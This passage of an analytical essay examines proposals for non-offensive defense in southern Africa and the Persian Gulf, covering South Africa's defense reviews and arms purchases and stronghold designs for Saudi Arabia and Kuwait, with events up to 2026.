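| Billions of 1995 rand | 1995 | 2001 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Operations and maintenance | 3.46 | 1.88 |
| Procurement and research | 3.51 | 2.62 |
| Total | 10.53 | 7.50 |

Total spending would fall by 29 percent, but spending on operations and maintenance would fall by 46 percent. Conetta and colleagues expected to save that much by scrapping old equipment that needed constant repair. That was optimistic for a force with 120,000 part-time soldiers to train. If its neighbors' budgets stayed the same, South Africa would still spend about 1.4 times as much as all of them together. A cut of this size could not equalize spending, so the plan relied on changing the type of force.

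Conetta and colleagues advised the smaller states to avoid prestige weapons, prepare their own terrain for defense and use proven equipment. They admitted that these measures could not guarantee the defeat of a large invasion, only increase the invader's losses and allow time for outside help to arrive. They wanted that help to come through SADC, with transport for regional missions organized so that no state could use it alone, much as in Møller's pooled forces.

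### How "primarily defensive" became law

The defensive wording in South African law is older than PDA's report. The interim constitution, which took effect in April 1994, required the SANDF to be "primarily defensive in the exercise or performance of its powers and functions". When Møller's circle held a conference with southern African researchers in March 1996, the defense ministry had already been circulating drafts of its new policy for nine months. Møller and the South African scholar Gavin Cawthra then edited a book, *Defensive Restructuring of the Armed Forces in Southern Africa*. The foreign researchers had joined a debate that South Africans started. Laurie Nathan, a Cape Town academic who had published a book on the subject in 1994, was one of the leading figures in that debate and drafted much of the new policy.

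South Africa's *National Defence White Paper*, which the cabinet approved in May 1996, states that "The SANDF shall have a primarily defensive orientation and posture." The government reasoned that because South Africa was so much stronger than its neighbors, a non-threatening posture would help build confidence among them. It added that cuts in its own forces might encourage others to disarm, though it wanted to keep enough strength to play an active part in the region. It also proposed a non-aggression pact, a regional arms register, a crisis hotline and advance notice of military exercises.

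But the White Paper's same list of principles also called for a "balanced, modern, affordable and technologically advanced military force", so both generals who wanted new fighters and researchers who wanted fewer of them could easily cite it.

Parliament adopted the permanent constitution on the day the cabinet approved the White Paper. The constitution's eleventh chapter, *Security services*, gives the force the main task of defending the country, its territory and its population within the limits of international law on the use of force, but does not use the phrase "primarily defensive". In the White Paper, the South African government explained that the interim provisions on defense would remain in force as transitional law. Parliament later put the White Paper's wording into an ordinary statute, and section 2(d) of the Government Gazette's *Defence Act, 2002* (2003) still requires the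 force to have "a primarily defensive orientation and posture".

International law forbids a state to start a war, but not to own an army that could win one abroad. Non-offensive defense concerns what the army is able to do, whereas "primarily defensive" could describe either the army's abilities or only the government's intentions. The Defence Review, which was to turn the White Paper into numbers of troops and weapons, had to decide which meaning applied.

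### The argument over the Defence Review

A working group of legislators, soldiers, officials, arms makers and academics drafted the South African government's *South African Defence Review 1998* (1998) over two years, with three national conferences and two rounds of regional workshops. The Review contains several ideas familiar from non-offensive defense. It recommends that the size and capabilities of the South African National Defence Force not appear threatening to neighboring states. The force should rely heavily on part-time soldiers, because other states can see them mobilize, and should spread its units out. Where practical and affordable, it should keep mobile and offensive units away from the borders.

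The government announced that it had left "manifestly offensive armaments" out of the design and limited the number of other weapons that gave "undue strategic reach", but it defined neither phrase. The key statement for the army's planners was that "appropriate offensive capabilities will be required at operational level". South Africa would never start a war but could carry one into enemy territory once attacked.

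PDA had objected to this when it appeared in the October 1996 draft. In *On the Threshold of Change*, Conetta, Knight and Unterseher (1996) welcomed the draft's emphasis on poverty as the main threat to South Africans and its ban on pre-emptive strikes. Late that month, however, the Council on Defence, which included the minister and the head of the armed forces, decided to remove the ban. The doctrine chapter of the final Review forbids South Africa to start hostilities but does not mention pre-emption, which governments often justify as self-defense.

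Conetta and colleagues regarded the defensive strategy as a political promise to neighboring states, unsupported by limits on the army's structure. If the SANDF kept the means for rapid cross-border offensives, it would also be able to strike pre-emptively. Other states might respond by seeking outside allies or buying weapons with more political than military value, such as Scud missiles.

The last of the four options the planners presented was a "purely defensive" force, under which the SANDF would fight only on South African soil. The table gives the final Review's figures, which cover only combat units.

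| | Full-time | Part-time | Annual cost (millions of rand) | Medium fighters | Attack helicopters | Transport helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, recommended | 22,000 | 69,400 | 5,010 | 32 | 12 | 96 |
| Option 2, long-term vision | 36,000 | 98,000 | 6,014 | 32 | 12 | 96 |
| Option 3, reduced force | 26,200 | 77,900 | 4,084 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Option 4, purely defensive | 27,200 | 82,000 | 5,912 | 44 | 16 | 64 |

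Option 4 would have cost 18 percent more than the recommended force. According to Conetta and colleagues, the planners wrote in the draft that it carried serious risks, could not move troops quickly enough and lacked the means to eject an invader. Conetta and colleagues replied that the planners had designed a poor example of a defensive force and then rejected the whole idea of one because of it. Finland, Sweden and Austria had defensive forces without these faults. Such an army can still expel an invader, but it launches its main counteroffensive only after wearing the invader down.

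The figures support part of this complaint. Compared with the recommended force, Option 4 has a third fewer transport helicopters and a third more attack helicopters. A defender covering long borders with few troops needs the transports more, and a neighbor will worry more about the attack helicopters. The complaint about cost is harder to judge, because the planners published no totals for the whole force, and Conetta and colleagues did not price a better version of Option 4 on the same basis.

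Conetta and colleagues also asked what the SANDF was preparing to fight. They estimated that France and Britain could each send no more than 30,000 troops to another continent. The Soviet Union and Cuba together had managed at most 100,000 in the last decade of the Cold War. Only the United States could send several hundred thousand, and it would need a long time and good local bases. Yet the planners judged that even their largest option could not stop a major invasion, but did not say how large an invasion they meant. Conetta and colleagues suspected that the needs of the arms industry, which had grown large under apartheid, had helped determine the force's size.

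In the Review, the South African government came close to agreeing about the region. It expected that for decades no African state or alliance would be able to invade South Africa by land without a major power's help. It still argued for keeping offensive forces because the more distant future was uncertain, a major weapon takes about ten years to acquire, and fighting at home would bring heavy losses. The planners warned that without strong conventional forces, South Africa would have to adopt methods "costly in terms of lives and territory lost". This worry is reasonable and applies to every country that adopts a non-offensive defense, but South Africa was less likely than most to suffer such losses.

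The government recommended Option 1 as the core from which a larger force could grow. Option 4, it concluded, needed more study.

### What the government bought

In 1999 the government ordered new weapons for about 30 billion rand. Shelton (2003), in *South Africa — Defence Transformation and 'New Security'*, lists four corvettes, three submarines, 30 light utility helicopters, 24 Hawk trainers and 28 Gripen fighters. Adjusted for inflation, the price was about three times the annual defense budget that PDA had proposed.

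| | PDA's force | Option 1 | 1999 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 20 air-superiority, 28 fighter-attack | 32 medium, 16 light | 28 Gripen, plus 24 Hawk trainers |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Submarines | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Larger patrol ships or corvettes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 700 | 1,214 | 0 |

Shelton thought that many readers had taken the White Paper as a plan for demilitarization, and that the Defence Review had then produced "an agenda for rearmament". He also reported that Idasa, a South African democracy institute, found that Parliament had not specifically approved the arms package when it concluded the Review. But the package does follow Option 1 closely, especially in its naval purchases.

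Still, it was an odd kind of rearmament for a country with a history of invading its neighbors. It included no tanks, infantry vehicles, heavy transport aircraft or other equipment for occupying territory. Four of South Africa's six neighbors have no coast, so corvettes and submarines could hardly threaten them. The Gripen can attack ground targets, but it is also a Swedish fighter of the kind that the Project on Defense Alternatives (PDA) had recommended for home defense, though new and far more expensive. PDA's proposed air force and Option 1 both had 48 fighters. The order mainly committed the SANDF to maintaining advanced ships and aircraft that had little to do with any threat the government had identified. In their PDA memo, Knight and Conetta had advised South Africa to "skip a generation" of equipment and wait for cheaper designs.

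Troop numbers moved more in PDA's direction. By Shelton's figures, the SANDF shrank from 104,000 people to 78,724. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organization, gives the approved strength as about 55,000 uniformed regulars, or 70,000 with civilians. PDA had wanted 40,000 regulars, or 50,000 with civilians.

### Lesotho, Congo and the regional security organ

In September 1998 about 600 South African soldiers entered Lesotho, a small kingdom entirely inside South Africa. Opposition parties were protesting an election result, and junior army officers had mutinied. Lesotho's prime minister had asked for help, and Botswana sent troops soon afterward. The South Africans expected little resistance, but Lesotho's soldiers fought back. At least eight South Africans died, and looters and arsonists wrecked much of central Maseru, the capital.

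South African officials described the operation as a SADC mission to restore order, but critics disputed whether SADC had properly authorized it. The defensive wording in the constitution and the White Paper did not prevent it, because both also allowed the SANDF to serve abroad to fulfil international obligations. PDA's design would probably not have prevented it either. The force that Conetta and colleagues proposed had 700 infantry fighting vehicles, 140 helicopters and an airmobile brigade trained for peacekeeping, while Lesotho had an army of about 2,000. Restructuring that would have reassured Angola or Zimbabwe could do little to reassure a neighbor this small.

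PDA's political advice was more useful here than its force design. In their October 1996 commentary, Conetta and colleagues had warned that the region might not yet be ready for South Africa to lead missions likely to involve combat. They recommended that South Africa stick to traditional peacekeeping and humanitarian work, perhaps for a decade or more, until SADC could command more demanding missions.

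SADC was already dividing over a larger war. In August 1998 Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia sent troops to the Democratic Republic of Congo to defend President Laurent Kabila against rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda. South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, chaired SADC and wanted negotiations. Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, chaired SADC's Organ on Politics, Defence and Security, created in 1996, and insisted that the Organ did not answer to the SADC summit. Mugabe presented the Congo operation as a SADC action, but South Africa rejected the claim. Within two months, each side had sent troops into another member state in SADC's name.

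PDA's plan would have required these members to run its cooperative security system. Shelton attributes the stalling of the organ to "technical difficulties", which understates a dispute between presidents over who could authorize a war. In 2001 the leaders signed a protocol that placed the organ under the summit and gave it a rotating chair.

The Congo war also complicates the view of South Africa as the one dangerous state among weak ones. Zimbabwe, with a fraction of South Africa's income, kept thousands of troops in Congo for about four years. PDA's advocates had expected the smaller states to concentrate on defending their own territory, but some of these states had ambitions abroad, and South African restraint gave them no reason to abandon them.

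### Did defensive principles cause the military decline?

By the 2010s the SANDF could no longer do much of what its government asked of it. In *The Military-Strategic Implications of the Decline of South Africa's Defence Capability* (2021), the South African officer de Jager mostly blames politicians and officials for deliberately demilitarizing the country by withholding money. De Jager argues that idealistic academics encouraged them, and that NOD principles "coded in the Constitution of 1996" and in later laws and policies had prepared the way for this.

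His legal point is roughly correct. The defensive phrase is missing from the main text of the 1996 constitution, but it survived as transitional law and then in the Defence Act. His causal claim is much weaker, partly because of the timing of the cuts. South Africa's Defence Review recorded that the number of medium fighters had fallen from 89 in 1989 to 51 because of budget cuts and obsolescence. The navy had lost all its destroyers and frigates between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, under governments that had no interest in non-offensive defense. Military spending fell from around 4 percent of GDP in the late 1980s, and a good part of that fall came before the 1994 election.

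The defensive principles did not require a small budget either. The planners' defensive option cost more than the force they recommended. PDA's design was cheap, but it reserved 35 percent of spending for procurement and research, a slightly larger share than in 1995. In the White Paper, the South African government justified cutting the budget by saying that nobody was threatening the country and that poor South Africans needed houses, schools and jobs. Those reasons would also have applied under an offensive doctrine.

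South Africa's offensive and defensive forces both weakened, whereas one would expect the offensive forces to shrink first and the defensive ones to stay healthy if NOD had driven the decline. According to de Jager's summary of the official 2015 Defence Review, whole classes of equipment had become obsolete at the same time, the main weapons had become unaffordable to run, and the force lacked mobility and could not meet its standing commitments. The air force grounded even its Gripens, part of the 1999 purchases, for about a year from 2021 after a maintenance contract lapsed. Such problems follow when a government buys expensive equipment and then does not pay to operate it.

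In *The 2014 South African Defence Review*, Cilliers compares the defense department's "long-term planning failures" with those of Eskom, the state electricity company. Eskom's power stations decayed in the same years, which defensive military doctrine cannot explain. This suggests a wider problem in state planning and funding.

The army's supply problems abroad are one good piece of evidence for De Jager. Planners in the 1990s designed the army to fight on or near its own territory, with short supply lines. Politicians adopted this defensive posture but then sent troops to distant African conflicts. The army had trouble supplying them, and by 2011 officials regarded designing for short supply lines as a mistake. The posture had limited what the SANDF could do, as NOD is meant to. Cilliers recommends building the force around what it actually does, such as peacekeeping, with a core that could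 expand in a crisis.

The 2015 Defence Review moved away from the old emphasis on territory and tied South Africa's security to the stability and prosperity of the region and the whole continent. Parliament approved this larger ambition, but the government did not fund it, and de Jager reports that the budget kept shrinking. By the mid-2020s South Africa was spending about 0.7 percent of GDP on defense.

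South Africa still sent troops abroad. Its soldiers fought in northern Mozambique from 2021 to 2024 as part of a SADC force, and in eastern Congo as part of another from December 2023. In Congo they lacked air support. In January 2025, 14 South African soldiers died when the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels captured the city of Goma. SADC ended the mission that March. Early in 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa told the United Nations that South Africa would also withdraw from the UN force in Congo, where it had served for 27 years, citing the need to consolidate the SANDF's resources.

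In Polity's *New defence review needed to tackle widening SANDF funding and capacity gaps* (2025), the defense analyst Helmoed Heitman calls the 2015 Review "still a sound basis if funded", but wants a new one that accounts for drones and guided mortar bombs. He would begin with South Africa's vital interests, which he says include the Cahora Bassa dam, the gas fields and the port of Maputo, all in Mozambique. Protecting these by force would require some of the reach that PDA had asked South Africa to give up, although this time Mozambique might well invite the troops in.

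## The Persian Gulf: rich states with small armies beside large ones

The southern Africa plan depended on restraint by the strongest state, but PDA's researchers began their work on the Persian Gulf with two of the weaker states, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Both had a great deal of money and few soldiers, and both bordered Iraq, which had one of the largest armies in the world. Iraqi troops overran Kuwait in August 1990, and Conetta and colleagues published their Middle East monograph in February 1991, as an American-led coalition was driving them out.

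| | Saudi Arabia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Territory (sq km) | 2,150,000 | 447,000 |
| Ground troops | 79,000 | 485,000 (965,000 with reserves) |
| Main battle tanks | 550 | 5,500 |
| Combat aircraft | 189 | 635 |
| Modern combat aircraft | about 85 | about 45 |

Iraq had six times as many regular ground troops as Saudi Arabia, twelve times as many with its reserves, and ten times as many tanks. The Saudis led only in modern aircraft.

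### Strongholds in front of the oil

The Saudi government had tried to compensate for its small armed forces by spending heavily. Defense took 18 percent of gross domestic product, and the kingdom typically spent as much as Iraq on armed forces one-eighth the size. It was building a mobile armored army modeled on NATO's, which required more skilled soldiers than the kingdom could find. The regular army had 40,000 troops for eight brigades, or 5,000 per brigade, while the US Army had more than 12,500 people per brigade. An air defense program that cost $12 billion in the 1980s still lacked the computer network meant to connect its parts. The army garrison nearest to the northeastern oil fields and coastal cities was 300 kilometers away.

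Conetta and colleagues chose a stronghold defense for Saudi Arabia and put most of it in one corner of the country, because an ordinary spider-and-web defense would have spread the troops too thinly. Even with three-quarters of Saudi ground troops in it, the web would have had only about 60,000 soldiers, or one for every 36 square kilometers.

Each stronghold would occupy 150 to 500 square kilometers and hold 2,500 to 3,700 soldiers, in two infantry battalions, two or three artillery battalions and one air defense battalion. Its 50 to 80 guns and rocket launchers would move among prepared firing positions and could hit targets 40 to 60 kilometers outside the stronghold. Each stronghold could therefore fire on an area of more than 10,000 square kilometers, and neighboring strongholds could support each other.

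Light cavalry near the border would first report an invader's strength and attack his scouts. Helicopters would then drop mines in his path and bring in anti-tank infantry, who would fight short delaying battles around the minefields with support from ground-attack aircraft. By the time he reached the strongholds, he would have lost time, fuel and vehicles. If he drove between them, he would come under artillery fire from both sides, and Saudi tanks would counterattack. Like the spiders in a web, the tanks would depend on the strongholds for supplies and air defense.

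Conetta and colleagues proposed seven or eight strongholds between the An Nafud desert and the Gulf coast, from Hafar al-Batin in the north to Qatif in the south. These would need about 500 guns and rocket launchers and 300 to 400 tanks. Saudi Arabia already had 420 longer-range artillery pieces and more than enough tanks, so it could drop its plan to buy as many as 700 American M1s for at least $4 billion. Even its older French tanks could serve as mobile anti-tank guns. The strongholds themselves would need at most 30,000 soldiers.

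Fire from the strongholds would reach perhaps 80,000 square kilometers, less than 4 percent of Saudi Arabia, but this area lay across the route from Iraq and Kuwait to the main oil fields. It is doubtful whether the defense would have held. By the rule of thumb that defenders can stop three times their own number, all 79,000 Saudi ground troops together could have stopped about 237,000 attackers. Iraq had around 350,000 troops in and around Kuwait in early 1991. Conetta and colleagues claimed only that taking the strongholds one by one would cause the attacker heavy losses and give the Saudis time to bring up reinforcements or find outside help.

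Conetta and colleagues also loosened the range limits in their arms export rules for the Gulf. They raised the limit for artillery from 50 kilometers to 60, and the combat radius for close-support aircraft from 300 to 600, because Gulf states had to defend more territory with fewer aircraft, often on several distant borders. This was sensible given the geography, but the Gulf is nowhere much more than 350 kilometers wide, so aircraft within the limit could bomb the Iranian coast from Saudi Arabia or the Saudi oil terminals from Iran.

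### Holding a third of Kuwait

Kuwait had 16,000 soldiers, 72 guns, a dozen rocket launchers and about 35 combat aircraft. Its commanders did not put the army on alert when Iraq massed troops at the border. On August 2, 1990, most of the invasion force came down the main highway in jeeps, trucks and buses, with tanks still on their transporters. Artillery could have badly damaged such a column. Iraqi artillery did heavy damage to Kuwait's Mirage squadrons at their northern base. Aircraft from the southern base fought for two days, until Iraq destroyed the runways.

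Kuwait is too small for a fighting retreat. Conetta and colleagues proposed three or four strongholds in the east, protecting about a third of the country, with five or six tank battalions to counterattack between them. Each stronghold would have 70 to 80 guns and launchers, more than a Saudi one, because the Kuwaiti air force would no longer support ground troops. The air force would operate only from the south and only against enemy aircraft. Light cavalry would guard the coastal cities against landings by helicopter or boat.

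Kuwait could afford the equipment. It needed at least 210 guns and launchers and had only 84, but in 1988 it had begun a $5 billion program to buy 250 American tanks, 40 fighters and 245 Soviet infantry fighting vehicles. Finding enough soldiers would have been harder. The strongholds alone would have taken between 7,500 and 15,000 of the existing 16,000, leaving few for the tank battalions, the cavalry and the helicopter-borne infantry.

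Conetta and colleagues acknowledged that Iraq could still have overwhelmed this force if it was willing to accept heavy losses. They hoped that the prospect of such losses would deter an attack, or that the force could hold the most valuable third of Kuwait until help came. The design would also have let Kuwait man its defenses early in the 1990 crisis without seeming to threaten Iraq.

The outside help was a weak point. Conetta and colleagues wanted the major powers to replace their intervention forces with units that could work only alongside a host country's defenses, mainly air defense, artillery, mine-laying and anti-tank infantry, with a few light mechanized units. No country would own more than a fifth of these units worldwide. They accepted that such a force could not have carried out Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, but thought poorer countries would not restructure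 their armies unless the major powers limited their forces in this way. But if Kuwait's strongholds had fallen before help arrived, it is hard to see who could have retaken the country.

### Rules for the arms trade

Nearly every Gulf state imported its major weapons, so exporters could influence the region's armies without waiting for a treaty among its rulers. Conetta and colleagues suggested that exporters stop selling the weapons most useful for invasion and subsidize the rest.

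| Restrict or ban | Allow or subsidize |
|---|---|
| Heavy and medium tanks and infantry fighting vehicles | Infantry anti-tank and air-defense weapons, including those on light vehicles |
| Tactical missiles with ranges over 100 km | Artillery with ranges under 60 km |
| Armored attack helicopters | Transport and mine-laying helicopters |
| Ground-attack aircraft and bombers with a combat radius over 800 km | Interceptors and aircraft for close support or battlefield attack, with a radius under 600 km |
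| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Mines and the means to lay them |

This resembles the sorting of weapons that Møller rejected, although Conetta and colleagues also considered doctrine, training and deployment critical. A more serious problem is that a ban on new sales does not reduce existing stocks. Iraq would have kept its ten-to-one lead in tanks, and Saudi Arabia would have lost the chance to narrow it. Anti-tank weapons could offset some of that lead, and the monograph also recommends military aid as a reward for states that cut their offensive weapons. It does not specify how much Iraq would have had to cut.

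### Why Iraq's prepared defenses failed

Iraq spent nearly six months fortifying occupied Kuwait, and its front line collapsed within days when the coalition attacked on the ground. An appendix to the monograph deals with this collapse, which was awkward for advocates of prepared positions.

The coalition had three times as many combat aircraft as Iraq and 25 times as many modern ones. It bombed for about a month with almost no opposition. According to Conetta and colleagues, Iraq made this easier by running its air defenses from a few central headquarters and relying on radar to find targets. Once the coalition had destroyed the headquarters and radars, local units had neither the equipment nor the authority to fight on their own. Iraq had also used its radars freely before the war, which gave the coalition plenty of time to study them.

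On the ground, Iraq put its worst-trained conscripts in front and held its best mobile units too far to the rear to support them. The conscripts dug in so deeply to survive the bombing that they could no longer maneuver. The coalition concentrated on destroying their artillery, and without it the minefields and ditches did little more than delay the attack. The defensive line also faced only one way, and its western flank was open, so the coalition drove around it. Iraq was also defending foreign territory, and had to control Kuwait's population at the same time.

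Most of the differences Conetta and colleagues found between Iraq's defenses and their own design are real, though they had an interest in finding them. The strongholds they proposed could fight in any direction and would have tanks nearby and their own short-range air defenses. Iraq, as the attacker, also could not have bombed Saudi strongholds unopposed for a month, because Saudi Arabia had about twice as many modern aircraft. Iraq's defeat in 1991 is therefore weak evidence that the design would fail against an Iraqi attack.

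The design is much less suited to resisting the United States, because fixed depots and groups of 50 to 80 guns are good targets for an air force that controls the sky, even if the guns keep moving. Conetta and colleagues made the same point about the Iraqi line, which they thought might have stopped Iran or Saudi Arabia but not the most advanced force in the world. This weakness hardly mattered to the Gulf monarchies, which had the United States on their side, but it was the main military problem for Iran.

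### Bringing Iran in

PDA designed forces for Saudi Arabia and Kuwait but not for Iran. Nader Entessar, a political scientist who specialized in Iran, discussed non-provocative defense in the Gulf in a book he edited with Hooshang Amirahmadi in the early 1990s. The book focused on Iran, covering its reconstruction after the war with Iraq and its relations with the Arab states and the superpowers. Non-provocative defense for the whole Gulf has to make Iran secure too, and Iran felt weak despite its size.

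*Toward Defensive Restructuring in the Middle East* treats the Gulf mainly as a problem of large armies threatening small ones. But according to *Iran's Defense Strategy* (2017), Iran spent much less on its forces than its neighbors did, both in absolute terms and relative to its size, and also faced a heavy American military presence. Its planners had few options, and missiles, small boats and allied militias were cheaper than a modern air force and could threaten the bases and shipping of a stronger enemy.

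Møller's *Security Models and Their Applicability to the Gulf* (2005) offered the fullest regional scheme. He considered which European methods might work in the Gulf and found few. He described the region as a triangle of Iran, Iraq, and Saudi Arabia with its smaller partners. Before 2003, Iran had the largest population and the most military power, while Saudi Arabia had the most wealth and friends. Any two might side against the third for a time, but he expected no such alignment to last. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which links Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, aimed to deter Iran and Iraq rather than include them.

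Møller sketched an alternative to "dual containment", the American policy of isolating both Iran and Iraq. Outside powers would first restore normal relations with Iran while containing Iraq militarily and giving the GCC defensive support. Later they would bring Iraq in as well, and eventually guarantee the security of all three parties. An arms control package would accompany these steps.

| | Iran | Iraq | GCC states |
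|---|---|---|---|
| Political steps | End state terrorism, become an associate GCC member | Drop territorial claims, become a GCC observer | Close US bases, open the GCC to others |
| Tanks | Cuts | Cuts | No cuts |
| Long-range fighter-bombers | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| Ballistic missiles | None over 100 km | None over 100 km | None over 100 km |
| Submarines | Give up | Buy none | Buy none |

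All three would also sign non-aggression treaties and keep a common register of arms. This package handled inequality better than PDA's export rules did, because the countries with the big tank fleets would make the cuts. But Møller asked a great deal of Iran, which would have given up the missiles and submarines it hoped would keep the US Navy away in exchange for an American promise.

The Gulf monarchies would have had to trust a promise too, since Møller wanted them to have American guarantees without American bases. The United States had needed months to assemble an army in Saudi Arabia in 1990, and forces sent from another continent may arrive after the war is lost. Møller thought the region before 2003 was more stable than people commonly assumed, partly because Iraq was much weaker after 1991. After the American invasion of Iraq, he wrote that nobody would ever know whether his alternative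 could have worked.

### What the Gulf states did instead

For a few weeks in 1991 a regional arrangement looked possible. On March 6 the six GCC states, Egypt and Syria signed the Damascus Declaration, under which Egyptian and Syrian troops already in the Gulf would form the core of an Arab peacekeeping force funded by the GCC states. The force would have offset the Gulf monarchies' shortage of manpower without requiring any country to restructure its army.

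The plan soon collapsed. Egypt announced in May that it was withdrawing its troops, and in July the signatories weakened the text so that each Gulf state could decide whether to invite foreign Arab troops. Gulf rulers worried that large Arab armies might stay too long or get involved in local politics. Iran objected to a Gulf security system that left it out. Kuwait signed a ten-year defense agreement with the United States that September, and Bahrain and Qatar made similar agreements within a year.

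Arms sales to the Gulf were the opposite of what PDA's rules called for. Kuwait ordered 218 M1A2 tanks and took delivery of its 40 F/A-18 fighters. Saudi Arabia bought 315 M1A2s and 72 F-15S strike aircraft. These purchases did not make Kuwait dangerous to Iraq, and even the Saudi tank fleet remained far smaller than Iraq's. The weapons made little sense as a self-sufficient defense, but they tied the buyers to American training, spare parts and political support.

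The United States also kept forces in the region. It stored equipment in Kuwait, based its Fifth Fleet in Bahrain and patrolled southern Iraq from Saudi airfields. Islamist opponents of the Saudi monarchy came to resent the American presence in the country, and in 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar. The United States moved most of its air operations to Al Udeid in Qatar in 2003.

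Iraq disarmed under compulsion. Security Council resolution 687, adopted on April 3, 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometers, under international inspection. The resolution also created a demilitarized zone reaching 10 kilometers into Iraq and 5 kilometers into Kuwait, and continued the ban on arms sales to Iraq.

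The 1991 ceasefire terms partly resembled a missing-link design combined with disengagement, except that one side imposed them on the other. They banned Iraq's long-range missiles but did not limit its tanks or troops, so it could still threaten Kuwait by land. In October 1994 Iraq again moved Republican Guard divisions toward Kuwait, and the United States rushed in reinforcements. The Security Council then demanded that Iraq pull the units back and not strengthen its forces in the south.

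Resolution 687 also showed that disarmament gives little reassurance when the other side does not believe it has happened. The United States invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. As Møller pointed out, Iraq's denials were true. In the weeks before the attack, Iraq was even scrapping a type of missile that exceeded the range limit. A government considering a defensive posture in exchange for security could conclude that giving up offensive weapons might not protect it.

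### Armies that rulers kept apart

A stronghold defense needs many reliable soldiers who know their ground and can fight without waiting for orders. Gulf rulers had reasons to avoid creating such a force, because Iraq's army had overthrown the country's monarchy in 1958 and Saudi Arabia had uncovered a plot among its own air force officers in 1969.

The Saudi National Guard had 35,000 members in 1991, nearly as many as the army, and Conetta and colleagues describe it as more a political counterweight to the army than a complement. They cite Lincoln Bloomfield's earlier finding that the monarchy refused to station regular troops near the main cities, the royal leaders or the oil fields. The Guard protected those places but did not train for front-line combat, an arrangement better suited to preventing a coup than to fighting Iraq.

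PDA's researchers proposed that the Guard protect the artillery and run the strongholds' supply system, so that it could still act as a check on the army. This was ingenious but risky, because the Guard, the less capable of the two rival forces, would control the army's ammunition. The strongholds would also have brought the army into the region the rulers had kept it out of. Qatif, at the southern end of the proposed area, is a mainly Shia town in a kingdom under Sunni rule, and the Guard had put down an uprising there in 1979.

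Møller saw a wider version of the same problem. He classed every Gulf state as weak, Iran less clearly than the others, because they had new borders, unresolved minority questions and little democratic legitimacy. Oil money had paid for a social contract that growing populations and uncertain revenues were threatening. A ruler in that position may prefer foreign protectors and expensive aircraft flown by a few carefully chosen pilots to a large trained reserve. The smaller monarchies also had few citizens to train, because most of their residents were foreigners.

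This explanation has limits. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait all introduced or revived conscription between 2014 and 2017, so their rulers were willing to give young men military training. The programs were small, however, and governments valued them partly for building national loyalty. The GCC's joint force, Peninsula Shield, did not impede Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Its best-known deployment was in 2011, when Saudi and Emirati units entered Bahrain to support the monarchy during mass protests.

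### From tanks to missiles and drones

After 2003 Iraq could no longer invade anyone, and Iran had no way to send an armored army across the Gulf. *Building “Hedgehogs” in the Persian Gulf Region* (2012), a study for the Pentagon by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, forecast economic warfare rather than invasion for 2025–2030. Iran might sabotage pipelines and wells, bombard oil plants and desalination works, or block the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers carry most Gulf oil.

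The study recommended export routes that avoid the strait, more missile defenses around economic targets, and weapons to keep Iranian ships and aircraft away. It called this approach "primarily defensive", the same phrase South Africa had adopted. But Iran would have had trouble seeing it as non-offensive, because the Gulf states would also acquire the means to attack Iran's air defenses and coastal missile batteries, and could threaten Iran's exports once they were less vulnerable themselves.

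The attacks came much as the study had described. In 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit vital Saudi energy facilities and briefly cut the kingdom's oil output by about half (Al-Mohanadi, *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel*, 2026). On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases and assets in the region, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *GCC defense ministers approve establishment of forward command in Kuwait* (2026).

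The strikes also hit targets other than bases. On March 11 an Iranian drone set fire to oil storage tanks at Salalah in Oman, a country that had mediated between Washington and Tehran. *The Gulf can no longer outsource its security* (2026), an opinion article from August, credits Gulf air defenses with intercepting the overwhelming majority of what Iran fired. It also cites a Qatari figure that 65 percent of the attacks on Qatar were against civilian targets, including airports, power stations and desalination plants. A ceasefire failed in the spring, and a memorandum in the summer lasted less than a month.

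PDA's strongholds would have done almost nothing about this. They work by giving up ground slowly, but a desalination plant has to keep running where it stands. Møller's two inequalities also fit badly. Under them, a defense is stronger than an attack if the attack fails. That test is clear enough when the attacker wants territory, but an air defense can stop nearly every missile and still leave a city short of water. On March 3, debris from an intercepted projectile set off an explosion in the industrial zone at Fujairah, the port where the Emirates' pipeline around Hormuz ends.

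Costs have also shifted against the defender. In 1991 a defender could buy many anti-tank missiles for the price of one tank. An Iranian attack drone now costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot interceptor costs about four million. Cheaper defenses may restore some of the defender's cost advantage. CSIS's *How Arab Gulf States View the Emerging Iran Deal* predicts that Gulf states will invest in anti-drone technology from Ukraine, which has had to shoot down such drones in large numbers.

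Several of PDA's less noticed recommendations remain more relevant than the strongholds. Conetta and colleagues wanted dispersed supplies, protected communications, interceptors in place of long-range bombers, and many short-range air defenses that could fight independently. All of these are useful against missiles and drones. Fighting independently has a drawback, though, because a missile may cross one small country on its way to another. Alotaibi (2026) complains in *The Gulf Arab States Need a Shield Built for Limited Trust* that Gulf defenses still too often wait for national permission to act. Good missile defense needs shared radar data and local units that can keep firing if the network fails.

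PDA and Møller both proposed a ban on missiles with ranges over 100 kilometers. It would have removed much of the Iranian threat, though drones and cruise missiles would have needed a separate limit. Yet Iran relied on such weapons because it could not match American or Israeli air power, and the war of 2026 is unlikely to have persuaded its leaders to give them up.

### Pacts and promises in 2026

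The Gulf states had combat aircraft that could reach Iran. The Combined Strategic Analysis Group's *Calculated Restraint* (2026), written by international officers at US Central Command, reports that these states avoided offensive action in the first months of the war for the sake of long-term stability. This restraint was a policy, which Iran could not have inferred from their forces. A more defensive Saudi air force also would not have removed Iran's stated reason for attacking, the American presence.

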